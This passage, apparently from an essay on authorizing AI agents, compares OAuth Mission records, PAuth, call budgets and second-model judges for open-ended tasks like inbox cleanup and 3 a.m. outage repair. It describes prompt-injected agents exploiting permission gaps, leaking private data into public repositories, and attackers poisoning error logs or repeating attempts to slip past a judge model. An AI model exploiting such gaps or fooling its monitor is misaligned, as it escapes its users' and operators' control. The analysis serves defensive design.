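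The weak point is the same translation step that PAuth depends on, although here the user sees the output. She would have to notice that the rule names one financial folder and may not cover next year's. South and colleagues tested none of this and left the reliability of the translation to future work. Their design limits where the agent can act but puts few limits on what it does there. An agent asked to correct one date in the project plan could still rewrite the whole plan.

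### A lasting record of the approved task

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, takes up what Kasselman and colleagues left out of scope: how a user's task becomes authority, and how later tokens stay tied to it. This Internet-Draft defines a Mission, a stored record of a task that a person has approved. One of its examples concerns a company's accounts:

1. The agent's program sends a description of the task. The goal is to reconcile the third quarter's invoices and post adjustments under $500. The description names the accounting system and sets an expiry date at the end of December.
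2. The authorization server works out the Authority Set, a list of permitted actions and limits, such as reading invoices issued from July to September. It writes the list in the format of Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry arguments.
3. The user reads the list and approves it.
4. The server stores the task and the authority, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each that would reveal any later change.
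5. Every access token that the agent then receives names the Mission and carries all or part of the Authority Set, and never more.
6. When the Mission expires or somebody revokes it, the server issues no further tokens. Tokens already issued work until they expire.

With a Mission, Alice could cancel the picnic without affecting her other tasks. The agent can also delegate part of its authority to another agent, whose token then names both of them. In the accounting example, the second agent may read invoices but not post adjustments, because the user allowed only the reading to be delegated.

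McGuinness acknowledges gaps in what a Mission controls. The accounting Mission allows at most 200 tokens but doesn't limit calls. If each token lasts five minutes, as in one of the draft's examples, the agent has nearly 17 hours of access, during which it could post any number of $499 adjustments. The basic draft sets no running totals and leaves them to an experimental companion. It also leaves the check on each action to a separate layer, and McGuinness warns that without one an active Mission "can become ambient authority". A service that supports only ordinary scopes won't enforce the $500 limit either.

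A Mission also cannot express a rule that an agent may read secrets and write documents but may not write the secrets into the documents. An agent whose Mission covers private and public repositories could therefore leak private data into a public repository, as in the GitHub demonstrations.

Two authorization servers may derive different authority from the same goal, and McGuinness accepts this as local policy. For interoperability, he would rather the program propose a specific list of permissions, which the server can narrow, than have the server generate authority from free text. But the program works for the agent, so the server's policy and the user have to catch any excessive permissions.

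When nobody can list a task's objects in advance, the draft recommends limits that apply to every object. For example, the grant for an agent that reconciles one customer's ledger doesn't need to list invoices. It can cover only that customer, up to a certain amount, with read-only access except for named actions, for one week. This is probably the draft's most useful idea for open-ended work, because it requires identifying the calls that no version of the task could need, rather than predicting which calls the agent will need.

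### Requests that imply no definite calls

A task is definite if its wording and the data that services can look up together determine which calls carry it out. Paying a quarter of a balance is definite even though nobody knows the amount at first. A task is open-ended if two careful people could complete it with different calls and both be right. "Sort out my inbox", "fix the outage" and "make room on Thursday for the auditors" are all open-ended.

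In PAuth, when a value depends on a model's judgement, the slice contains a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the service asks the user. If the agent has to judge each of 300 messages in an inbox, the user could face hundreds of questions. Alternatively, the mail service's model might turn the request into a fixed rule, such as deleting every newsletter older than a month. The user wouldn't see the rule, and a hijacked agent could delete everything the rule allows.

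Sharma and colleagues advise agents to plan first and then submit a fuller request for the user to confirm. This works fairly well for the inbox. The agent reads the 300 messages with read-only permission and proposes to archive 240, delete 45 and reply to 15. The user checks the deletions and the drafts, then approves the list. The agent decides what to propose while it can't change anything, and the user knows exactly what will change when she approves. The agent can still read all her mail, so it should have no way to send anything out while it reads. The picnic follows the same pattern, with an open-ended search on Monday and a specific booking on Tuesday.

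An outage doesn't divide so neatly, because each change is also a test. The agent restarts a server to see whether the errors stop, and its next step depends on the answer. Suppose a shop's website fails at 3 a.m. The agent can reach 200 servers, and the repair will take 40 calls, of which 12 change something. (These numbers are invented.) The company has four ways to authorise the work:

| Choice | Questions to the engineer on duty | What a misled agent could still do |
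|---|---|---|
| A wide grant | None | Anything an administrator can do on 200 servers |
| A request before each change | 12 | Whatever she approves without looking closely |
| A budget of ten restarts and two reversed releases, with no deletions, for two hours | None, if the budget is large enough | Restart ten healthy servers and undo two good releases |
| A second model that judges each change | None, or a few after refusals | Whatever the second model wrongly approves |

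A wide grant restores the website fastest if nothing goes wrong. A Mission could at least end the grant when the incident closes. But wide grants tend to grow. The essay *Mission Shaping Is Not Enough* describes companies that approve a template of permissions for each kind of task. When an agent stalls because it lacks a permission, widening the template is easier than handling an exception, and after enough stalls the template allows nearly everything.

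Asking before each change fits what Chen and colleagues want for irreversible actions, since the engineer approves one restart of one named server. If each answer takes her two minutes, the outage lasts 24 minutes longer. Repeated prompts also wear people out, as South and colleagues warn, and someone woken at 3 a.m. may approve them without reading them. Somebody also has to decide which calls need approval, and a mistake there either causes unnecessary prompts or lets a critical call through without one.

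The essay reports a test of this trade-off on AgentDojo. IBAC, a system that derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, blocked all 240 injection attempts in its strict mode, which limited permissions to specific recipients and resources. However, this mode also made extra requests for predictable steps. In the permissive mode, some attacks succeeded because a broad permission happened to cover the action the attacker wanted.

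A budget lets the agent choose its steps but limits how many calls it can make. If each permitted call can do at most h of harm and the harms simply add up, n calls can do at most n × h. For example, ten refunds of at most $40 each can't cost a shop more than $400. Restarts come close to meeting these conditions. Deleting the customer database doesn't, because a single call would be disastrous, so the budget has to exclude deletion altogether. A budget also does little to protect secrets, since an agent that reads a single access key may have read enough to do any amount of damage.

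One component has to track the total, because two payment services that each enforce a $500 limit together allow $1,000. When an agent resumes after a pause, the essay recommends carrying over what it has already spent, because a fresh budget would let a misled agent spend up to the limit again. Choosing the limits also takes experience of past outages, which most people who want help with a full inbox lack, unlike an operations team.

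A second model can judge calls that nobody listed in advance. Based only on the request to fix the outage, it could approve a restart of the payment server and refuse a download of the customer table. But the chance of at least one error grows with the number of calls it judges. If it wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate calls, the agent has only a 45% chance of making all 40 calls in the repair without a refusal (0.98⁴⁰). If it wrongly approves 1% of harmful calls, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰). A real attacker might do better by learning from each refusal.

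The judge also needs information that can mislead it. To tell whether a restart makes sense, it has to read the error logs, and an attacker may be able to write to those by sending the website a strange request. Without the logs, it can judge only whether restarting servers generally fixes outages. PAuth's model avoids most of this problem because it translates the request once, before the agent has read anything. For the same reason, it can't help with steps that depend on the logs. A second model therefore makes more sense within a budget than in place of one, because the budget limits the damage its mistakes can do.

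During an outage at 3 a.m., there may be nobody available to approve even the budget. *The Mission Model*, an essay on the same idea as McGuinness's draft, accepts three substitutes for live human approval: a template that somebody approved earlier, a formal written policy, or a standing delegation from the service's owner that others can verify. It rules out a model's guess about what the company would want. An operations team can write its outage budget in advance and have the authorization server apply it when an outage happens.

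Permission is easier to tie to an open-ended task when the task is limited to a known location. Chen and colleagues describe Diana, who asks an agent on her computer to clean up her downloads folder. Nobody can say in advance which files it should delete, but the permission can cover only that folder and expire when the task ends. If the agent decides that clearing system-wide caches would also help, it has to ask for further permission.

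When a task is confined to the inbox, a sensible limit depends on what the user can undo. The agent may archive and label anything, move up to 50 messages to the trash, and send nothing. Gmail's scopes can't express this, because `gmail.modify`, which an agent needs for archiving, also permits sending. A program between the agent and Gmail has to enforce the limit, and the user has to trust whoever runs that program.
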